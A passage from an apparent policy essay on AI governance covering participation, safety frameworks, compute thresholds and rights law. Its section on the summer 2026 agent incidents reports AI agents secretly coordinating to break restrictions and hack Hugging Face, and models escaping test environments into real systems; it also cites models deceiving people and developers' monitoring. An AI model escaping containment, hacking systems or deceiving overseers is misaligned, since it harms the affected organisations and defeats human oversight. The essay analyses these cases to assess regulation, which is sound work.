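| Notice, consultation and bargaining | Works well where workers have unions, since employers still need them | Works badly, since few people have an employer |
| Taxes or pledges that pay for transfers | Help people who lose their jobs, though the Windfall Clause may never apply | Essential for people without wages, but a government could cut them |
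| Public ownership with votes | A modest income and some influence over companies | One of the few remaining ways to influence companies, if citizens control the votes |

OpenAI has applied its framework for the slow case to 921 American occupations. The criteria are whether AI can do a meaningful share of the tasks, whether a person is still central to the work, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep people employed. If an accountant can prepare a tax return in half the time, her firm needs as many accountants as before only if it sells twice as many returns. Bargaining suits such cases well because she is still necessary, so her union can ask for shorter hours or a share of the savings, and because the union knows far more about her office than Congress does.

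Laws can keep some people necessary for longer. A Brookings commentary recommends licensing and minimum staffing rules in teaching and care, on the grounds that people ought to do these jobs. In the bargaining example, a similar rule would stop the insurer from replacing the claims handler, however cheap the AI became. But someone has to pay for the required staff, so a rule that doubled a nursing home's staff could improve care and still make the home too expensive for some families.

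None of this would be enough if AI could do nearly all work for less than it costs a person to live. Most people would then need income from taxes or ownership, and a union of former workers would have little to bargain with. Supporters of redistribution have the better case here, provided that people gain legal control of the money while they still have leverage. That may mean using strikes and votes now to win shares in AI companies, even though union members would often prefer wages.

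Sweden's unions tried something similar in the 1970s, when they were among the strongest in the world. The economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to union-controlled funds. Business owners fought the plan fiercely. The government introduced a much weaker version in 1984, and the centre-right coalition that won the 1991 election abolished it. Alaska's fund has lasted far longer, probably in part because it pays every resident instead of giving power to unions. Sanders's fund would also pay everyone, but unlike Alaska's, it would take assets from shareholders, and companies would fight hard to keep half their stock.

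## Public participation or expert judgement in governing AI

If Americans owned half of every large AI company, someone would still have to decide when a new model was too dangerous to release. Most owners couldn't run the safety tests, but they would be among the people harmed by a wrong decision.

People who bear a risk have a claim to help make decisions about it. A family living below a dam has more to lose from a flood than the company that sells the electricity. But people who know the technical facts should make the decisions that depend on them, because residents can't determine by vote whether the dam's concrete will hold.

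Under Chauncey Starr's rule, engineers estimate a risk and the public decides whether to accept it. With AI, these two tasks are hard to separate. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model helps people make biological weapons. She has to choose whether to test it with novices or trained biologists, and how many harmless homework questions it may refuse in order to block one dangerous request. Her training helps with the first choice, but not with deciding how much the inconvenience to students matters.

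### Arnstein's ladder

Officials can claim public participation after only holding a meeting. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts such claims by how much power citizens had over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and took most of her examples from it and similar schemes.

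| Rung | What citizens get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Committee seats that officials use to win support | Residents sign for a new centre that only refers them to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | An agency offers childcare classes to a father whose baby died after a hospital sent them home |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no way to answer back | An official explains in technical terms why a white district gets four playgrounds and a black one gets two |
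| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions that officials may ignore | Surveys and public hearings |
| 5. Placation | Advisory roles, or too few seats to win a vote | Many Model Cities committees |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | Philadelphia residents hold five of eleven seats and can block plans from going to the city council |
| 7. Delegated power | The main say over a programme | New Haven residents hold eleven of 21 seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |
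| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | Farmers in Alabama elect the board of their own cooperative |

Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities gave residents a significant share of power, and in all but one of those, residents got it through angry demands. Arnstein also took seriously the arguments that full resident control can cost more, clash with professional standards, and leave residents in charge of a programme with too little money to succeed.

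The ladder measures power rather than the quality of decisions. In Denver, consultation alone produced a better plan. Planners had assumed that residents overcharged by local shops needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their wage cheques, so the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

### Participation and its critics

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues for participation in AI, on the grounds that people who live with a system know things its designers don't, and that helping to build it can give them skills and some control. Its best example is Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who work on machine translation for African languages. Members needed no qualifications to join. They collected text, built models, judged the results and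 voted on what to discuss, and they produced benchmarks for translating from English into 39 African languages.

A company can take Masakhane's published work, build a product and keep the profits. The Māori speakers behind Te Hiku Media's speech recognition tried to prevent this from happening with their own data. They recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days, then refused to share it with companies. Birhane and colleagues count such refusals as participation too.

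They also warn that participation can make an unjust arrangement look legitimate. In the 1920s, for example, Britain ruled much of tropical Africa through local chiefs, who used their own authority to enforce colonial rules. They also say that consultations run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force. By that standard, a police department that had asked a hundred residents about face recognition would still need a law authorising its use.

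In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and her co-authors call the misuse of participation exercises "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work is easy to overlook. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked pictures for ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million images that researchers used to train and compare vision systems. Their labour helped build AI but gave them no say over it. Sloane and her co-authors want developers to recognise this as work. They also propose a shared database of failed participation projects, which would be useful because organisations have little reason to publicise consultations that changed nothing.

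### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

One experiment used public input to change a model. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to choose between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write one. They recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, who submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements.

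The researchers removed duplicates, abuse and statements that training could not act on, which left 275. Software then split the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Group A contained about two-thirds of the participants. If 90% of group A and 40% of group B agreed with a statement, about 73% of all participants would agree with it, but its score would be only 0.36. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included.

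*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it is a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects minorities better than a simple vote would, but only if they vote differently enough for the software to detect them. Wheelchair users spread across both groups, for example, could still lose every vote. In practice, the public put more emphasis on accessibility than Anthropic had.

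About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public asked more often for balance and objectivity, and tended to describe good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

- The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.
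- The two models did almost equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).
- When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.
- Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness. There was a barely significant difference in harmlessness, but the paper labels that measure inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

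There was only one public constitution, so nobody can tell whether the public's involvement reduced the bias or whether any list with more positive wording would have done so. The researchers also made many choices themselves, such as excluding people who had never heard of generative AI and including 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution.

On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation. The participants' votes shaped an experimental model, but Anthropic decided what to do with the results. It later used a principle on disability rights from the experiment in its Claude 3 models, so the public had some influence on a real product. But nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build more powerful models at all. Arnstein described a similar case, in which poor mothers said in one survey after another that they wanted playgrounds, without knowing that free health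 insurance might have been an option.

Deliberative polls are meant to reduce uninformed answers. The organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefings, let them talk in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. In November 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal to hold one on AI agents. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more willing to accept agents doing these riskier tasks with safeguards, such as requiring users to approve an action before it became final.

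This is also consultation, although the participants had time to think. The companies helped choose the subject and can ignore the answers. They could have moved it up to partnership by agreeing in advance to adopt any safeguards that a large majority supported, or to keep the product off the market until the two sides had settled their differences.

### Whether AI needs more democracy

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that many of these decisions don't need special democratic approval, that existing institutions already govern much of the field, and that wide participation takes so much time and money that it creates injustices of its own. He also thinks the public can overlook moral problems, and that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather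 make government agencies more democratic.

Arnstein's evidence supports him on how much time participation takes. Some Model Cities residents went to three to five meetings a week. Those who took part tended to be upwardly mobile workers, whose views were a poor guide to what the unemployed and the young wanted. If AI companies held public meetings about every model, people with spare evenings and a strong interest in AI would probably dominate them. Choosing participants by lot and paying them, as courts do with juries, would make the meetings more representative but wouldn't reduce the total time they take.

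Himmelreich's trust in existing institutions is harder to defend. Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor and mostly Black part of New York, had 450,000 people in the 1960s, as many as Cincinnati. Its residents could vote, yet it took a lawsuit for the area to get its first member of Congress in 1968. People harmed by an AI system are often in a similar position, too few or too scattered to interest a legislature.

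Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer eight sceptical arguments of this kind. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but mainly object to dismissing it before people have agreed on what it means. This is fair, because Himmelreich's objections apply much more strongly to mass meetings than to a small paid panel with a narrow task.

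The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks much of this debate rests on a mistaken picture of politics. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he argues that democracy's great achievement is to keep struggles for power peaceful and sometimes get good policies out of them, and that it can't replace those struggles with disinterested discussion. Model Cities fits this account well, since most residents who shared power had organised and threatened to block their city's grant. Online votes about a chatbot give participants no such leverage.

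### Who speaks for humanity

Researchers who study existential risk often say that they are protecting humanity. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp asked whether humanity agrees with these researchers. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Cremer and Kemp object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which defines existential risk by the loss of a vast possible future instead of by human extinction. In the 2024 version of their paper, they argue that this definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist values that most people don't hold, and that it suits elites who help to cause the danger. Under this definition, it could be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived contentedly on Earth for a million years but never built digital minds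 or settled another planet, even though many people would be delighted with that future.

The definition matters less when the danger is that AI kills everyone, since people with almost any values want to prevent that. It matters more when a remedy is itself risky. Someone who counts trillions of future lives may accept a dangerous technology now because it could make those lives possible, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today has less reason to take the risk.

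Reliance on grants makes it difficult to criticise the field from inside. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants by Open Philanthropy for potential risks from AI up to December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk. In a post about their paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and the paper was published. But a field that claims to act for everybody needs critics who can disagree with its funders without risking their own grants.

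In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science policy office, argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They said that limiting the dangers required studying the technology together with the people and institutions around it. Engineers could call a welfare agency's model safe if it followed instructions perfectly, but families would have good reason to disagree if it cut them off because the agency had decided not to help them.

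### Who checks the companies now

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to Starr's division of labour. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, with advisers nominated by over 30 governments. The report summarises the evidence but doesn't recommend policies, so governments still make the decisions. This puts the public on the third rung, informing, although citizens of democracies can act on what they learn when they vote.

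*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 international experts ranked AI risks. Participants in a Delphi study answer in several rounds and see how the group replied in between. This is a sensible way to pool estimates of how likely each harm is. But whether a small chance of a pandemic should rank above the certainty of many unfair job rejections depends on values, and AI experts have no special authority over those.

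The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit will see much more than the writers of any public report, but their independence depends on who can dismiss them. Residents in Philadelphia received more than $20,000 a month from the city and spent part of it on their own planners, so they could get expert advice without having to trust city hall's experts. Something similar would be possible for AI if a public panel, not the company, could choose and replace the evaluators.

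Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. As reported, it gives the public no role, so it doesn't reach even the lowest rung of the ladder.

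Outside auditors can catch what a company's own staff miss, but financial auditing shows how they can fail. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. It approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients.

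Two California bills from 2025 took opposite approaches to overseeing those who evaluate AI systems. AB 1405, as drafted that year, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced by Jerry McNerney, would have allowed the attorney general to license private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone and the victim sued, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence. Developers would have chosen their own certifier, so a lenient one might have attracted more customers. Arthur Andersen had a similar reason to please Enron, whose accounts it audited.

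SB 813 would also have reduced the public's role, through juries, in deciding whether a company was careless. Juries are among the few institutions that combine ordinary people's authority with expert knowledge. Jurors hear experts from both sides and then make the decision themselves, which puts them near the top of Arnstein's ladder. Under the bill, a certifier's approval could have settled much of the question before a jury heard it. Supporters could reply that good certifiers would prevent injuries, whereas a jury can only award money afterwards.

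### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%.

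Several criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented how it had set its tolerance. Nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance, including public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and industry forums, neither of which involves the public.

The companies have nevertheless made choices that other people might reject. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company says what chance of such an event it would accept, so outsiders can't tell how many expected deaths it has agreed to. A disaster that kills 5,000 people causes five expected deaths a year if its annual probability is one in 1,000, and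 500 if it is one in ten.

OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to take competitors into account. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. That lets the least careful company influence how much danger everyone else faces.

These scores describe documents, so a company that consulted people without writing it down would get no credit. They also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy. Even so, they contrast with the constitution experiment, in which Anthropic asked 1,002 people how a chatbot should talk to them. The framework that dealt with mass deaths did not commit Anthropic to asking anyone outside the company how many deaths it should risk.

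### Testing whether participation helps

Participation might improve decisions, or it might only make people more willing to accept them. A trial in hospitals that plan to use an AI system to sort patients could help distinguish these effects. Some hospitals would be randomly assigned to have a panel of experts approve the safeguards. The rest would use the same experts alongside patients paid to take part, who could send the plan back. A year later, assessors who didn't know which hospitals had involved patients would count missed emergencies and complaints.

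If the patients' hospitals made fewer mistakes, participation would have improved the decisions, as it did in Denver. If they made just as many but people trusted them more, it would have added only legitimacy. Researchers should survey patients who served on no panel, because those who did may simply have enjoyed being heard. A third group of hospitals could consult patients without giving them any power. If trust rose as much there, critics would have good evidence that companies can win approval by consulting people who have no say in the decision.

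Researchers could compare panels of experts with panels of ordinary people by hiding known flaws in the safety plan for an imaginary AI model and seeing which panels find them. This would avoid judging the panels by real outcomes, which is impossible when the risk is extinction. I expect experts would be better at noticing a faulty test of hacking ability, and ordinary people would be better at noticing that nobody outside the company could challenge the plan.

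## Regulation by computing power and capability

Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to set rules for advanced AI instead of leaving safety to the companies' own frameworks. Most of these rules cover only the few models that took the most computing power to train. Many people who worry about catastrophe favour this approach, but structural critics object that it leaves out most of the systems that already harm people.

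### Why start with the largest models

Training one of the largest models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can do it and a small agency could keep track of them all. Before training begins, companies can estimate how much computation it will take from the number of chips and how long they will run, but nobody can measure how dangerous the model will be. A regulator can therefore use the estimate to act before anyone gets hurt, which matters because a court can order compensation after a car crash but not after a pandemic that kills everyone involved.

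The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a compute threshold, a legal line based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

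### Counting the calculations

The calculations are called FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Engineers usually estimate them like this:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which takes two calculations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

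A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is under the EU's line. One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, needs about 3.8 × 10^25 and is over it. American state laws use a line of 10^26, which the larger model would have reached only with about 41 trillion tokens.

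Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, although the model competed with some of the best American ones.

### From SB 1047 to the laws in force

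| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter (applies since August 2025) | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, secure the model | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost above $100 million | Plan for safety and shutdown before training, no unreasonably risky release, yearly audits | 72 hours |
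| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 (enacted in 2026) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, plus yearly independent audits | 72 hours |

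SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. SB 53 has no such ban and instead requires a large developer to write its own framework, decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and follow what it wrote (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). No state agency can reject the framework for being too weak. New York's legislature passed a ban like SB 1047's in 2025 but dropped it when amending the RAISE Act to match California's law.

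Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these state laws as sharing one template. Illinois's main addition is the audit. A pre-signing version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars auditor fees that depend on the result. Similar rules applied to Arthur Andersen, and they didn't stop it from approving Enron's accounts. The developer also picks and pays the auditor, who mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

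The penalties vary even more than the duties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annualised revenue of $65 billion, as Anthropic reportedly had last summer, that is about eight minutes' revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be nearly $2 billion. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeated violations. SB 1047's fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, though mostly in cases of actual or imminent harm.

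### The Sanders–Casar plan

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would go much further than any of these laws. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until that department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train or modify a model above the threshold, or release one that wasn't already out. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

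The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The ban relies on a capability threshold, which is set by what a model can do, and its sponsors define that threshold broadly. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that chatbots that pass exams in law, medicine and mathematics already meet that standard. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, which language models have done in tests for years. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but the department or the courts would have to decide how much deception would bring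 a system under the ban.

Support for the bill doesn't follow the usual divisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, even though its sponsors blame "AI oligarchs". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors for acting but wanted something "more measured".

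Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that, as of 2 December 2026, the Senate bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. Sanders declared an emergency in a speech that day, but only a president's declaration has legal effect. He plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and can hold hearings and schedule votes. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, however, and Trump could veto this one. One of Trump's executive orders already rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

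### What a count of FLOP misses

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between training computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to justify a fixed threshold. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, performed worse than Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B, released the following year, because better data and methods compensated for Llama's lower training computation. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

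The computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance also keeps falling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

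Computation spent when people use a model doesn't count towards these thresholds either. A model can often solve harder problems without further training if it reasons for longer, uses tools or makes many attempts. If 1,200 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model each write 10 million tokens, at about two calculations per parameter per token, they use 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP in total, less than a three-thousandth of what training took. A large group of agents can therefore do a lot of damage with far less computation than it took to train the model.

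Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Small systems and large companies

Structural critics have a different complaint, that these thresholds miss smaller models that harm people. The COMPAS risk score, the hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs, and the face recognition that helped to put innocent people in jail would all escape regulation even if the thresholds were ten times lower.

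The state laws define harm just as narrowly. SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. SB 53 would not apply if a welfare agency's software wrongly took $2,000 from each of a million families, even though they would lose $2 billion in total.

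These laws also don't limit the size of companies, so one company could own every chip, data centre and advanced model in the country and still obey them all. In California, the public learns little about what goes wrong because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois's act also reserves the regulation of AI to the state, so a law about catastrophes may stop Chicago from passing its own rules on the much smaller systems that its police and employers use.

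The simplest reply is that no single law has to do everything. The AI Act also bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones, regardless of the model's size. This reply is much weaker in the United States, which has no comparable federal law, and weaker still where a frontier-model law blocks local ones.

Defenders of compute thresholds also say that critics expect too much of them. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using computation only as a first filter, to select models for closer scrutiny. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and twenty models exceed the threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones. Regulators could then find most of the dangerous models by testing twenty instead of 1,000. As training gets cheaper, more dangerous models will fall below the threshold, so it will need regular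 updates. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027.

Revenue thresholds partly answer the complaint that safety rules protect big companies from small rivals. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but only a company with over $500 million in revenue needs a full safety framework. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. Such a company could build a very powerful model and avoid most of the law's requirements.

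Capability triggers most closely match lawmakers' concerns, but no one can test a model until it has been trained. Tests also miss abilities that only appear with better tools or more time. The AI Act combines several triggers. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its capabilities or its reach, and it presumes high reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company whose model is above the compute threshold can try to show that the model isn't dangerous. This approach handles unusual models better than a fixed threshold does, though companies and the Commission may argue for months about a model's status.

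### The agent incidents of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI found out on 20 July. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from external contractors' test environments and got into organisations' real systems. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave the model internet access.

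All three companies earn far more than $500 million a year and almost certainly train models above 10^26 FLOP, so the revenue and computing thresholds did not exempt them. SB 53 was the only one of the state laws in force at the time, and it requires reports of only four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of these must involve a death or an injury. A third must involve harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported losses near $1 billion.

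The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI arguably had to report its agents' behaviour, because they organised in secret to break their restrictions during a test of hacking rather than deception. The Anthropic and Meta cases fit less well, since badly configured tests let the models out and the models may not have deceived anyone at their own companies.

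Even a clear duty to report would have given little warning. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so OpenAI would have had until 4 August, or until about 23 July under the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from using models internally, and to follow what they wrote. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards that weren't in place during the test, California could fine it.

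The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would probably have done better. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, also calls for a report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cyberattack. It is less clear how the code applies to a model that a company is still testing and hasn't put on the European market, and the Commission could not fine anyone under this part of the AI Act until 2 August.

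*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, gives these incidents as a reason for the bill. A pause that began early enough would have prevented them, because the companies couldn't have trained the models. Requiring approval before release wouldn't have helped, since the agents did their damage during tests. A pause that began after a company had trained a model might not stop the company from testing it, because testing isn't among the activities that The Standard lists, which are training, modifying, fine-tuning and releasing. The planned department would monitor models at every stage, which addresses the problem more directly if its inspectors can see how a company isolates a test.

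From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, without naming companies, of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary includes nothing resembling the attack on Hugging Face, either the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow or OpenAI read it narrowly. The legislature could fix both problems by requiring a report whenever a model breaks into a computer that its developer had no permission to enter.

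## Rights law and competition law as the alternative

Many structural critics would rather use rights law and competition law than laws about the largest models, which do nothing for a tenant rejected by a small screening program. These two older kinds of law apply to AI of any size. Rights law lets people challenge what an AI system did to them. Competition law limits how companies gain control of a market and what rivals may agree among themselves. Both can be judged by their record of enforcement.

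### From a low score to a settlement

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat. A public agency would pay much of her rent through a housing voucher, and she had references showing that she had paid on time for 16 years. The managers rejected her because a program called SafeRent had given her a low score, and they told her they didn't accept appeals.

Under American housing law, tenants can sue over unequal results without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. A tenant first has to show that a particular practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The company then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. The tenant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the same purpose.

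Louis and another tenant sued SafeRent in May 2022. They argued that its scores hurt Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit histories and ignoring the vouchers. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge let the main discrimination claims go ahead. The company settled without admitting fault, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million, including legal fees. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years and to have outside experts validate any new score for them.

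By then Louis had moved into a flat that cost $200 a month more, according to the Associated Press. The settlement still helped many people who had never sued. But no court ruled that the scores were discriminatory, so tenants who challenge another company's software will have to prove their case from the beginning. They may also get less federal help. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting Louis's legal arguments, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal results.

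### Who can use which right

| Tool | Who can use it | What they must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| US anti-discrimination law | The person harmed, or an agency | Unequal results that the company can't justify, or intent | Compensation and a changed practice |
| EU data-protection law | The person affected, or a regulator | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Human review, an explanation, sometimes compensation |
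| EU AI Act's prohibitions | Regulators, though anyone can complain | Use of a banned practice | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Regulators, though anyone can complain | A system on the high-risk list and a neglected duty | Corrections, withdrawal from sale, fines |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | The person whose face or fingerprint a company took | Missing notice or written consent | $1,000, or $5,000 if the company was reckless |

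The European right against automated decisions has a loophole, because a company can pay somebody to approve whatever the software recommends. Courts have partly closed it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's human review of some drivers' dismissals was little more than symbolic. The EU's highest court ruled the same year that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

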